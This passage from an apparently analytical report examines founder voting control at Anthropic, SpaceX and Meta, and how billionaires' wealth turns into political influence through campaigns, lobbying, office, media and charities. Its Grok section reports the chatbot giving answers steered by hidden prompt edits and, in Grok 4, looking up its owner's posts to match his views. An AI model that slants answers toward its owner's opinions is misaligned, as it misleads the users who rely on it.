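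Founder control ends if fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 days. A founder can lose membership by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause, according to a Reuters article republished as Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026). The death of any one founder would change little, but the votes would become more concentrated as members left. With three remaining, two could direct a majority of the company's votes. The founders' successors also count towards the minimum, according to the Reuters article, so the group may outlast its original members. If founder control ends, the trust still elects most of the board, and its own share does not expire.

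### OpenAI, Meta and Alphabet

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has kept his position without a founder's block of votes. The board dismissed him on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and he was back four days later. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that most of the directors who had removed him left. Under the restructuring of October 2025, a non-profit foundation appoints OpenAI's board, so the company's formal structure still gives no founder a majority. Altman's dismissal and return show the risk of relying too much on formal powers, including those of Anthropic's trust, because a board with the legal right to dismiss a chief executive can still fail if the staff will not work for anyone else.

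Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, are closer to SpaceX. Both have a class of shares that carry ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority of Meta's votes by himself, while Larry Page and Sergey Brin have had a majority at Alphabet only by voting together. Alphabet also has a large class of shares with no votes, which lets it pay employees in stock without weakening the founders' control. SpaceX could use its Class C shares in the same way.

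These differences affect how much depends on one person. Shareholders cannot outvote Musk or Zuckerberg to overturn a mistake. At Alphabet one founder can withhold support from the other, and at Anthropic at least four founders must agree. This protects against one person's bad judgment, but less well against a mistake that close colleagues share. Anthropic's seven founders have worked together for years, and two are brother and sister.

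### Wealth and control come apart

Lichtenberg reports that an Anthropic founder can give away up to 98 percent of their shares and keep an equal say in Founder LLC. At $85 a share, the remaining 2 percent would be worth about $400 million. The founder would then rank far below the world's richest people but keep the same influence over the Class F vote. If all seven founders kept their pledge to donate 80 percent, they would together own about 2.6 percent of Anthropic and still have the deciding vote on most shareholder matters.

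Musk can also separate some of his votes from his money, but with more restrictions. Class B shares normally lose their extra votes when he sells them or gives them away, though gifts to certain non-profits and charitable trusts are exempt. The same generally happens if he pledges them to a lender, which discourages him from borrowing against them. The registration statement lists only 237,530 of his shares as security for personal debts, all of them Class A and worth about $32 million at the offering price. But he could pledge his other Class A shares, worth about $115 billion, without giving up any ten-vote shares.

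A large stake or fortune can also carry few votes. Amazon and Google together own far more of Anthropic than its founders do, but they are among the main holders of its Class N shares, which carry votes only where the law requires them. An investor who bought every Class A share would still have only 49.9 percent of the general vote. Jensen Huang is several times richer than any Anthropic founder, but Nvidia has a single class of shares and he owns less than 4 percent of them. Other shareholders could easily outvote him, although his reputation makes that unlikely. A measure that shrinks a fortune may therefore leave the owner's votes unchanged.

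### Is founder control worth the risk?

Supporters of founder control argue that public shareholders are often impatient. A rocket company may need to lose money for years before a new vehicle works, and a founder who could lose the next election of directors might abandon it too early. The argument is especially strong for an AI company that may need to turn down revenue for safety. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities, and has chosen not to build image and video generators so that it can use its computing power for research and safety. It warns investors that such decisions may hurt its financial performance in the short, medium or long term. Shareholders who want faster growth cannot vote out the founders over these decisions.

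But Anthropic has other protections. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' interests against those of other people and its public purpose, which makes it harder for investors to sue over a costly safety decision. The trust already chooses most of the directors. The founders' share makes it harder for other shareholders to replace the remaining directors or force through other changes. It also prevents shareholders from acting if the founders drift away from the mission, and nobody can guarantee that the founders will stay committed to it for decades.

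Critics put more weight on being able to correct mistakes. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about children's safety, after years of resisting shareholders who had raised the issue at annual meetings. Zuckerberg held most of the votes, so those shareholders could not win without his support. Under one vote per share, they might still have lost, since other investors might also have preferred the revenue, but they would have had a chance to persuade those investors.

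A controlling founder with a small economic stake also has less financial incentive to avoid mistakes, because other shareholders bear most of the loss. If Anthropic's seven founders together owned 2.6 percent of the company, a decision that destroyed $10 billion of its value would cost them about $260 million in total and other shareholders the rest. Founders with a small stake also lose less money when they give up profit for safety, so whether the small stake is a defect depends on how they use their votes.

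Supporters of dual-class shares have some evidence from share returns. Ritter, as reported by Lichtenberg, compared technology companies that have gone public since 1980 with similar stocks. In the three years after listing, companies with dual-class shares returned about 19 percentage points more than those stocks, while companies with a single class returned 2.4 points less. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that founder control hurts investors from the start, but it does not show that the extra votes caused the higher returns. Investors accept weak voting rights most readily from companies they badly want to own, so the strongest companies may be the ones most able to impose them.

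Three years is also too short to test the main objection, that a founder's judgment may get worse, or stop suiting the company, long after the listing. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste, who followed American companies for longer, found that dual-class companies tend to start with higher valuations than similar single-class ones, but that any such premium disappeared within about six to nine years. That fits the critics' account, although valuations can fade for other reasons as companies mature. Meta's settlement came 14 years after its listing, while SpaceX and Anthropic have been public for less than a year. Share prices also reflect only investors' losses, so a dual-class company could perform well for decades and still be dangerous to depend on if a founder's mistake mainly harmed people who own no shares.

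## How private wealth becomes influence over institutions

Voting control lets a founder direct a company, but it gives no power over a parliament, a newspaper or a university. Founders who want to influence those institutions have to give money, offer officials something they need, take office themselves, or own the places where people get their news. Researchers have measured some of these channels much better than others, and different people can block each one.

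### Campaign money

US law lets a person give only a few thousand dollars directly to a candidate for each election. But people and companies have been able to give unlimited sums to super PACs since 2010, when the Supreme Court decided *Citizens United v. FEC* and a lower court extended its reasoning. These groups campaign for or against candidates but must stay formally independent of them. The Federal Election Commission weakened that independence in March 2024 by allowing super PACs to coordinate canvassing with campaigns, according to Fortune (2024). Donald Trump's campaign could then leave much of its door-knocking to Musk's America PAC, which looked for people who rarely voted.

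Musk spent about $290 million on the 2024 elections. One count is at least $288 million (Thadani, Ence Morse and Reston, *Elon Musk donated $288 million in 2024 election, final tally shows*), and another is slightly higher (Wright and Leeds-Matthews, *Elon Musk spent more than $290 million on the 2024 election*). He gave $515 million for the 2026 midterms, according to Porter (2026, *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk's Election Failure Revealed*). America PAC refunded $20 million after the election, which would leave just under $500 million. That is still more than any other donor has given in a single American election cycle.

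The sum was small for Musk, about 0.06 percent of a $900 billion fortune. The same share of the median American household's net worth, which was about $193,000 in 2022, would be roughly $110.

Most of the midterm races Elon Musk cared about went badly for him. *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (Mesa, 2026) reports that he spent more than $200 million supporting Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for a Senate seat in Texas, but Paxton lost to James Talarico, the first Democrat to win a Senate race there since 1988. The state's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, also lost, after receiving $5.5 million from Musk. Nationwide, 44 of the 106 candidates Musk backed lost. In 2025 he had also spent heavily on a losing candidate for Wisconsin's Supreme Court.

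We can't tell from this how many votes the money changed. Musk said after the midterms that he felt "pretty foolish", but added that the result might have been much worse without his spending. Trump might also have won in 2024 without the money. The best evidence comes from field experiments, in which campaigns contact some voters at random and leave others alone. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 of these in 2018 and estimated that contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Campaigns can raise turnout more reliably than they can change people's choices, and money probably has more effect in primaries, where voters can't use party labels to choose.

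### The AI industry's two networks

AI money in the midterms came mainly through two rival networks of super PACs. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its largest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stronger safeguards (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Dario Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million.

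AI super PACs spent $79 million in 68 House and Senate contests. Leading the Future had spent $24.7 million by July, according to Molly White's tracker at Citation Needed, and spent about $10 million more on the general election. That suggests at least $35 million for the cycle, with most of the rest of the $79 million coming from Public First. CNBC (2026) reports that by July the two networks said they had raised more than $200 million. Both also have affiliated non-profits that can campaign on issues.

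The table shows the results of some of the contested races, using figures from Sataua (2026), *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*.

| Race | Leading the Future | Public First | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R), including money from a group that promotes data centres | None listed | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
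| Montana 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | None listed | Flint lost, 45.7% to 51.5% |
| Florida 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Nebraska, Senate | None listed | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

Leading the Future came closest to a clear success with the defeat of Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. The network wanted to make an example of him. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, and Public First had outspent Leading the Future by nearly two to one. It is hard to tell whether the network's attack worked or voters just preferred Lasher.

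Both networks then became cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October, and attributes the retreat to public anger about data centres and jobs. In South Carolina, Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Voters across the country rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

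Political groups often make their results look better by quoting a win rate. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, breaks down the record of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, which said it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. The same caution applies to Musk's record, in which 62 of his 106 candidates did not lose. According to White's earlier article, *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, crypto and AI super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side in the twelve competitive races decided by the morning after the midterms.

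A donor can still gain from backing a candidate who will win anyway, because the winner votes on bills, sits on committees and may remember who helped. Alex Keena, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, argues that donations mostly shape which subjects a party takes up. In his view, Musk "basically gets to steer a political party" even after a bad election (Rogelberg, 2026). This is plausible but much harder to measure than seats won, because a party may take up a donor's favourite subject for its own reasons. Such influence is also limited to the party that took the money. Democrats, who will control both houses of Congress from January, have promised to investigate Musk's companies and his work in government.

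### When rich donors oppose each other

Rich donors often spend against one another. In Texas, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman spent $16.5 million backing Talarico. In Kentucky, Musk gave $10 million to a group supporting Nate Morris for the Senate, while crypto super PACs supported Andy Barr, who won the nomination and the seat. The two AI networks opposed each other in New York and Florida. White told NPR that their fight mirrors the commercial competition between OpenAI and Anthropic (WYSU, 2026).

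Musk had given $445.6 million by mid-October. Four of the best-known Democratic donors, Hoffman, Mike Bloomberg, and George and Alexander Soros, gave $230 million between them, about half as much. Talarico's own fundraising probably did more to offset Musk's money than any billionaire did. He raised $64 million in the third quarter, compared with Paxton's $18 million.

Donors offset each other's influence only when they disagree. They have less reason to disagree about California's Proposition 40, a proposed tax on billionaires, because most of them would pay it.

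### Access and lobbying

Political donations secure meetings with officials more reliably than they win elections. In an experiment published in 2016, Kalla and Broockman worked with a political organisation whose members, all campaign donors, asked 191 congressional offices for a meeting about a bill. The organisation told only some of the offices, chosen at random, that the members were donors. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when they knew they would meet donors. The experiment did not test whether the meetings changed any votes.

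Researchers can't run randomised experiments on larger donors, so claims about what these donors receive depend on timing. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) argues that the industry's gifts to Trump's inauguration clearly won it favourable policies. The centre campaigns for stricter limits on political money. Trump already favoured light regulation of business before the AI companies gave him anything, which weakens the argument.

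Jensen Huang's dealings with the White House show how hard it is to tell what caused a policy change. In April 2025 the US government restricted sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier export rules. In July, days after Huang met Trump, the company announced that the government would allow the sales. Huang may have persuaded the president, but officials also described the change as part of trade talks with China over rare-earth magnets.

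Access to political leaders may depend less on a person's wealth than on what they run. *The Oligarchy Problem in American Foreign Policy* (Sitaraman, 2026) reports that at the G7 summit in June 2026, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind sat on either side of Trump, and Amodei sat next to President Macron of France. Google owns Hassabis's company, and many people who were not at the table are far richer than Amodei. Governments wanted to talk to the people who decide how the leading AI models develop. SpaceX has similar leverage because armies use its Starlink satellites.

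Officials can also ignore a donor. In mid-2025 Musk campaigned against Trump's main tax and spending bill, months after paying for much of Trump's ground campaign. Congress still passed the bill, which ended a tax credit of up to $7,500 for buyers of electric cars, including Teslas. During the quarrel, Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts. The two later reconciled, but a president with a secure political base could evidently do without his largest donor for a while.

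Public disclosure is a weaker check. Lobbyists must register and report their clients, but a founder who phones the president usually doesn't have to report the call. Still, other politicians can undo most of what lobbying achieves. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, lists company influence among the causes but classes it as reversible. It rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse.

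### Holding office

Some rich people seek political office themselves instead of working through politicians. In *Billionaire Politicians* (2023), Daniel Krcmaric, Stephen Nelson and Andrew Roberts searched the biographies of more than 2,000 billionaires around the world and found that over 11 percent had held or sought political office. These billionaires tended to aim for powerful positions, leaned to the right, and won around 80 percent of the elections they entered.

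The share of billionaires who enter politics varies widely by country and is much higher in autocracies. It was under 4 percent in the United States and about a third in China, where many billionaires have sat in the National People's Congress or its advisory counterpart. The Communist Party decides who gets those seats, so they may reflect the party's control over business as much as business's influence over the party. The study counts the billionaires who enter politics but doesn't measure what they do there. Oxfam's January 2026 estimate that billionaires are 4,000 times more likely than ordinary people to hold office has the same limit.

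David Szakonyi measured what political office is worth to a business by comparing Russian firms whose owners or managers narrowly won seats in regional legislatures with firms whose candidates narrowly lost. Since luck largely decides a very close election, the two groups should otherwise be similar. Over a term, the winners' firms gained about 60 percent in revenue relative to the losers', and their profit margins rose by about 15 percentage points. Most of these people were not billionaires. Russian courts and newspapers are also weak checks, so the gains would presumably be smaller in a country where both work well.

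American voters have rejected several very rich candidates. Bloomberg spent about $1 billion of his own money on the 2020 Democratic primaries and won only American Samoa. Meg Whitman, the former head of eBay, spent $144 million on the 2010 race for governor of California and lost by 13 points. In November 2026 the billionaire Vivek Ramaswamy lost the race for governor of Ohio. These losses are consistent with the high success rate in the cross-national data if billionaires mostly run where they expect to win or where elections are not competitive. Other American billionaires have won, including Trump and JB Pritzker in Illinois.

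A wealthy founder can gain public power by appointment, without facing voters. Musk led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a task force set up to cut federal spending, for about four months in 2025 without being elected or confirmed by the Senate. His money had helped him get the position, and he used it to push for the closure of the US foreign aid agency and the dismissal of many thousands of civil servants. Courts blocked or reversed some of these actions, and a judge later ruled that DOGE's access to sensitive personnel data had broken the law. But by the time courts ruled, staff had often left and programmes had stopped.

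### Newspapers and social media

An owner can change what a news outlet publishes without persuading any official. Jeff Bezos, who has owned The Washington Post since 2013, stopped it from endorsing Kamala Harris shortly before the 2024 election. More than 250,000 readers cancelled their subscriptions, but the decision did not change. Larry Ellison, Oracle's co-founder, helped finance his son David's purchase of Paramount, which owns CBS, and Oracle holds 15 percent of TikTok's US business.

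In a 2019 study, Gregory Martin and Josh McCrain measured how a change of owner affected local television news. After the Sinclair group bought a set of stations, their coverage of national politics rose by about a quarter, mostly replacing local news, and their coverage shifted to the right compared with other stations in the same markets. Viewership fell slightly, so the stations were probably not responding to what audiences wanted.

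Musk bought Twitter for $44 billion in 2022 and renamed it X. The platform can reorder what each user sees. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Germain Gauthier, Roland Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users in 2023 to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks. People who moved from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more conservative on several questions, though their party loyalties did not change. They were about five percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, and about seven points less likely to view Ukraine's President Zelensky favourably.

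Switching people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. The experimenters' explanation is that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and that users kept following these accounts after it was switched off. If so, a short period of algorithmic promotion can have lasting effects that a later correction may not remove.

In a separate experiment, Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder X feeds without the company's help. They moved hostile partisan posts up or down in the feeds of about 1,250 users for ten days during the 2024 campaign. Users' feelings towards the opposing party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale. That is small for one person, but the researchers compare it with about three years of change in such feelings across the country.

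These experiments show that the ranking of posts can alter political attitudes, but not that Musk ordered the algorithm to favour conservatives. Using data from 2020, two years before he bought the company, Twitter's own researchers found that its algorithm amplified the mainstream right more than the left in six of seven countries. The lean could come from promoting whatever keeps people reading.

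Evidence of direct intervention by the owner is narrower. In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported, from interviews and internal documents, that engineers had multiplied the reach of Musk's posts by 1,000 after President Biden's post about the Super Bowl drew more views than his. Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic later found that views of Musk's posts more than doubled from about 13 July 2024, and suggested that X might have changed its algorithm. However, 13 July was also the day Trump survived an assassination attempt and Musk endorsed him, so interest in Musk's posts would have jumped anyway.

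### Grok's answers

Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, answers questions for users of X. On several occasions its behaviour has followed either the company's instructions or Musk's opinions, but the evidence about who was responsible varies by case.

In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt, the hidden text that guides its answers, instructed it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI co-founder confirmed this, blamed an employee who had acted without approval, and removed the line. In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt, directing Grok to give a specific answer on a political topic. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, had often posted about attacks on white farmers there. Many people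 inferred that he was behind the change, but xAI never named the person responsible, and there is no public proof that it was him.

In July 2025, xAI's newly released Grok 4 searched for Elon Musk's posts before answering some controversial questions, including which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this, published the search terms, and found no instruction in the prompt to consult Musk. xAI said the model had reasoned that its opinion should match the company's and had looked up its owner's views. If so, an owner's views can influence a chatbot without anyone intending it.

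The clearest link to Musk's wishes is from the same month. After Grok told a user that the biggest threat to Western civilisation was misinformation, Musk called the answer idiotic and promised to fix it. The next day, Grok's answer was low birth rates, one of Musk's regular themes. The New York Times then put 41 political questions to successive versions of Grok. By July, updates had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those on government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mainly social questions. This mixed pattern would be odd if someone had simply set out to copy all of Musk's opinions.

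These episodes show that a few lines of text can change what Grok tells a very large number of people, but not that readers changed their minds as a result. Users noticed each change within days, partly because the changes were clumsy, and xAI began publishing its system prompts after the May episode. A gradual change made through training would be much harder to spot.

### Research and charities

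Gifts to charities and researchers can influence policy through organisations that look independent. Marianne Bertrand and colleagues compared grants from the foundations of large American companies with the comments that charities send to federal agencies about proposed regulations. They found in 2021 that a charity became more likely to comment on the same regulation as a company soon after receiving its money, and that the two comments were more alike. This can happen without bribery, because a company may fund charities that already agree with it but could not otherwise afford to take part. An official who reads both comments would still overestimate how broad the support is.

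AI companies give to both charitable and political causes. In February 2026, Anthropic announced $20 million for Public First Action, a non-profit linked to the Public First super PACs, on condition that none of it went to elections. The condition has limited effect because the grant can free up other money for elections. OpenAI's foundation committed $250 million to help workers and communities cope with AI and to test ways of sharing its gains, according to Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks*. This research could be valuable, but it also means that an organisation with a large stake in OpenAI will help choose which remedies are tested.

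The sums could become much larger. If Anthropic's seven founders keep their pledges, they will give away shares worth about $114 billion at the November price, more than the Gates Foundation's endowment. Seven donors would at least make different choices, and an applicant rejected by one could apply to another. Universities and charities can protect themselves further by taking money from many sources and publishing their contracts, though this would be difficult in a field where most donors made their money from AI.

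### Does policy follow the preferences of the rich?

The studies so far each cover one channel. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to measure the combined result in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a specific change in national policy. For each question, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among people at the 90th percentile, added the positions of the main interest groups, and recorded whether the government made the change within four years.

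Gilens and Page found that the views of middle-income people seemed to affect policy when considered alone, but this effect almost disappeared once affluent people and interest groups were included in the same statistical model. With the other two groups held constant, the government adopted about 18 percent of changes that one in five affluent people supported, and about 45 percent of those that four in five supported. Interest groups, especially business groups, also had a substantial effect of their own.

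Critics replied that the two income groups usually want the same thing. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found in 2017 that majorities of both groups agreed in 1,594 of the 1,779 cases, or about 90 percent. In the other 185, the affluent got the outcome they wanted 53 percent of the time and the middle group 47 percent, and the gap in support between the two groups averaged only about 11 points. Because the groups' opinions move together so closely, their effects are also difficult to separate. Omar Bashir showed with simulated data in 2015 that the method could miss real influence by average citizens. He also noted that the model explains only about 7 percent of the variation in which changes the government adopted.

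Gilens replied that if middle-income people get what they want only because richer people want it too, they have no protection when the two groups disagree. This is a fair point in principle, but the 185 cases are too few, and the disagreements in them too mild, to show how large the problem is. Later research in Germany found a similar tilt towards the better-off. German parties depend much less on private donations, so campaign money is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Politicians' backgrounds and lower turnout among the poor may also matter.

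The "affluent" in these data are also not especially rich. The 90th percentile was a household income of about $146,000 in 2012, so the findings apply better to dentists and managers than to billionaires. Page and two colleagues later surveyed 83 wealthy people around Chicago, whose median wealth was about $7.5 million, less than a hundred-thousandth of Musk's fortune. Brookings' *Should America have trillionaires?* (2024) summarises this research as finding that the wealthy were less keen than the public on spending for education and healthcare, preferred lower taxes, and were more likely to contact officials.

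If Gilens and Page are right, policy follows preferences that millions of affluent people share, so it doesn't depend on any one of them. Musk's control of X and his months at DOGE come closer to a single point of failure, because in both cases one man could give an order and have it carried out before anyone else could object.

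## When dependence on one person becomes a single point of failure

Many institutions rely on rich people without being fragile. Reliance makes an institution fragile when the person is a single point of failure, a term engineers apply to people as well as machines. In NASA's (2018) safety glossary, the term covers any independent element, "hardware, software, or human", whose failure would cause a mission to miss its objectives or lose its equipment or crew.

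A founder is a single point of failure only if a vital function depends on them, no substitute can act in time, and nobody can overrule them.

Calling someone a single point of failure requires naming a specific function that depends on them, such as paying a hospital's staff or keeping an army's satellite link open. A function can depend on a company without depending on its founder. If Musk died tonight, SpaceX's engineers could presumably keep its satellites running tomorrow. The functions that depend on him personally are narrower, and include choosing most of the board.

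Whether a substitute can act in time depends on how long the institution can wait. Suppose a charity with a year of reserves loses its main donor. It survives if finding another takes eight months, but not if it takes eighteen. With two years of reserves, it would survive either way, even with no more donors. Similarly, NASA requires a spacecraft to tolerate at least one failure without catastrophe, but for some parts, such as a pressure vessel, a spare is impractical, so designers control the hazard with a safety margin instead.

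The power to overrule a founder matters most when the founder is still in charge and wrong. Nvidia's other shareholders could outvote Huang, but SpaceX's could not outvote Musk, so of the two, only Musk cannot be overruled inside his company. A government could still overrule either man by law if it acted soon enough. After a founder dies, the test is whether anyone else has the legal authority to act.

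### What substitutes are worth

If a function depends on one holder of money or power who has a 5 percent chance of failing in any year, the function has a 40 percent chance of failing at least once in ten years. The 5 percent is an illustration, because nobody has measured how often founders fail in this sense. For comparison, an average American man's chance of dying within a year is under 1 percent at 55, Musk's age, and roughly 7 percent at 82, Ellison's.

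Now suppose three people could each perform the function alone, and one person's failure doesn't make the others more likely to fail. The function fails only if all three fail in the same year. If each has a 5 percent chance of failing in a given year, the chance that all three do is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0125 percent, which is an average of once in 8,000 years.

Engineers distrust figures like this because one cause can disable several parts together. They often allow for such common-cause failures with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. In this model, a fraction β of each part's failures strikes every part in the group at once, and the rest strike one part at a time. If each of three parts fails with probability p, the chance that all three fail is about

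βp + ((1 − β)p)³

If a tenth of failures hit all three holders together, the chance that all three fail is about 0.5 percent, forty times the figure for independent holders. Separate failures contribute only 0.009 percentage points of that total. Adding even dozens more substitutes would hardly help if the same cause could disable them too.

| Fraction of failures that hit all three holders (β) | Chance that all three fail in a year |
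|---|---|
| None | 0.01% |
| 1% | 0.06% |
| 10% | 0.5% |
| 30% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 2.5% |
| All | 5% |

*Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, reports that one standard checklist puts β, the share of failures that come from a shared cause, between 1 and 10 percent for industrial sensors and valves. Nobody has a comparable estimate for rich people. The model also tends to overstate the risk because it assumes that a shared cause always disables everyone, whereas in a real crash one donor might have sold their shares in time.

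### Why founders may fail together

Rausand and Lundteigen list shared features that make machine parts fail together, including design, software, maintenance staff, procedures and location. AI founders are similarly linked because most of their money is in shares that tend to fall together, as they did in early November. A university that replaced one AI donor with three others might therefore see all three cut their grants in the same month.

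Founders can also share mistaken beliefs. People who made their money in the same industry, often in the same few cities, may hire the same advisers and hear the same arguments. If they all underestimate a danger, relying on three of them is little safer than relying on one. And if they all live in one country, its government can pressure them all.

Engineers address this by making the substitutes different from one another. A donor whose money is in farmland would be a better backup for an AI founder than a second AI founder. A public agency might be better still, though it would depend on politics instead of share prices.

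People also change their behaviour when others join them, which machine parts don't do. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan warned that adding guards at nuclear sites could increase the risk it was meant to reduce. Each new guard might be working for the attackers, and guards might slack off if they expected colleagues to do the work. In one of his illustrative models, a lone guard is 75 percent effective and each extra guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six provides no protection.

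That result depends heavily on the numbers chosen. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that if each new guard instead reduced colleagues' effectiveness by 5 percent of its current level, a larger force would approach perfect security. He noted that no public data showed which model was right. A larger force can also require two people to be present for any critical task, as is routine in handling nuclear weapons. Sagan's concern still seems relevant to rich backers, because each of three donors may assume that another will rescue a failing institution.

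### When more holders mean more danger

Substitutes reduce the risk that something important won't get done, but they increase the risk of harm that any one holder could cause alone. If three independent holders each have a 5 percent chance of causing the harm in a year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent. For N independent holders who each have probability p, it is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

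The holders of these fortunes don't have to be malicious to do harm. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes people who all want to do good but judge a plan's value with some random error. If the plan is harmful, the person who most overestimates its value is the most likely to go ahead. In one example, each person has about a 16 percent chance of mistaking a harmful plan for a good one, so with four people the chance that at least one acts is about 50 percent. Many landowners in nineteenth-century Australia could have released wild rabbits, and it took only one wealthy grazier to do it.

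Another of their examples is cooling the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the atmosphere. They imagine governments doing this, but several founders could afford it. Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated in 2018 that a programme would cost a little over $2 billion a year in its early years. If 50 people could pay for it and each had a 1 percent chance a year of deciding to, there would be about a 40 percent chance that at least one of them would start within a year.

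Breaking up a large fortune could therefore increase this danger unless each share is too small to cause the harm. If Musk's $900 billion belonged to 45 people with $20 billion each, 45 people could pay for the programme instead of one. If it belonged to 9,000 people with $100 million each, none of them could pay for it without persuading others to join.

The holders can also agree to act only after a vote. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (2026) works through the probabilities for a military alliance whose members might fail to retaliate against a real attack or mistakenly retaliate against an imagined one. The table applies the same method to independent holders who each have a 5 percent chance of either error.

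| Who decides | Chance that a harmful action goes ahead | Chance that a needed action doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 5% |
| Any one of three | 14% | 0.01% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.01% | 14% |

Requiring all three holders to agree almost eliminates rash action, but it lets one person block something everyone needs. A two-of-three majority is much less likely than a single holder to make either mistake. If a tenth of errors are common to all three holders, the majority's risk of each mistake rises to about 1.1 percent, which is still well below a single holder's 5 percent.

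Anthropic's founders need four votes out of seven to direct their controlling share. On the same assumptions, the probability that four or more would back a harmful decision is about 0.02 percent if they judge independently, and about 0.5 percent if a tenth of their errors are shared. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from shared errors.

Bostrom and colleagues point out that giving one person the sole right to decide, for example by letting only the tallest person act, would also remove the unilateralist's curse. This is an argument for concentrating some kinds of power, but it leaves that person's errors uncorrected. A majority vote does better in their model because extreme judgments don't determine the outcome.

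They also concede that the historical record may not support waiting for agreement. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most colleagues with access would probably have voted against the leak. A later reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, discusses this concession. A rich patron who funds research that every committee has rejected can make the same defence. It is most convincing when the patron can lose only their own money, and much weaker when a mistake would harm people who had no say.

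### Why very large holders do not average out

Some institutions depend on a total, such as all the money donors give to a field of research. With many small donors, one donor's bad year usually coincides with another's good year. If 100 donors have equal fortunes that vary independently, each with a standard deviation (a measure of the typical size of a swing) of 30 percent a year, their combined fortune has a standard deviation of 30 percent divided by the square root of 100, or 3 percent.

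Gabaix (2011), in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations*, explained why this cancelling fails when some units are very large. His granular hypothesis is that many swings in the whole economy begin as shocks to individual large companies, the "grains" of the economy. If every unit is equally volatile and the shocks are independent, then

volatility of the total = volatility of each unit × √(sum of the squared shares)

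Suppose one donor has half of all the money, 50 others have 1 percent each, and each fortune varies independently by about 30 percent. The squared shares add up to 0.25 + 50 × 0.0001 = 0.255, whose square root is about 0.505, so the total varies by about 0.505 × 30 percent, or 15 percent. That is five times as much as with 100 equal donors, and nearly all of it comes from the largest fortune. If donors gave a fixed fraction of their wealth and a field normally received $10 billion a year, its funding would typically swing by $1.5 billion instead of $300 million.

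Gabaix calculated that if the US economy consisted of a million equal companies, each with output that varied by 12 percent, total output would vary by only 0.012 percent, roughly a hundredth of the real figure. When he used companies' actual shares of sales in 2008, he got 0.63 percent, before counting any knock-on effects. He found that shocks specific to the 100 largest companies could explain about a third of the variation in US growth.

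In this account, growing larger does not make a company more stable. When Walmart opens more supermarkets, the same managers make decisions for all of them, so the new stores do well or badly along with the old ones. Similarly, a founder who adds a social network to a rocket company owns more kinds of businesses, but they all still depend on one person's judgment.

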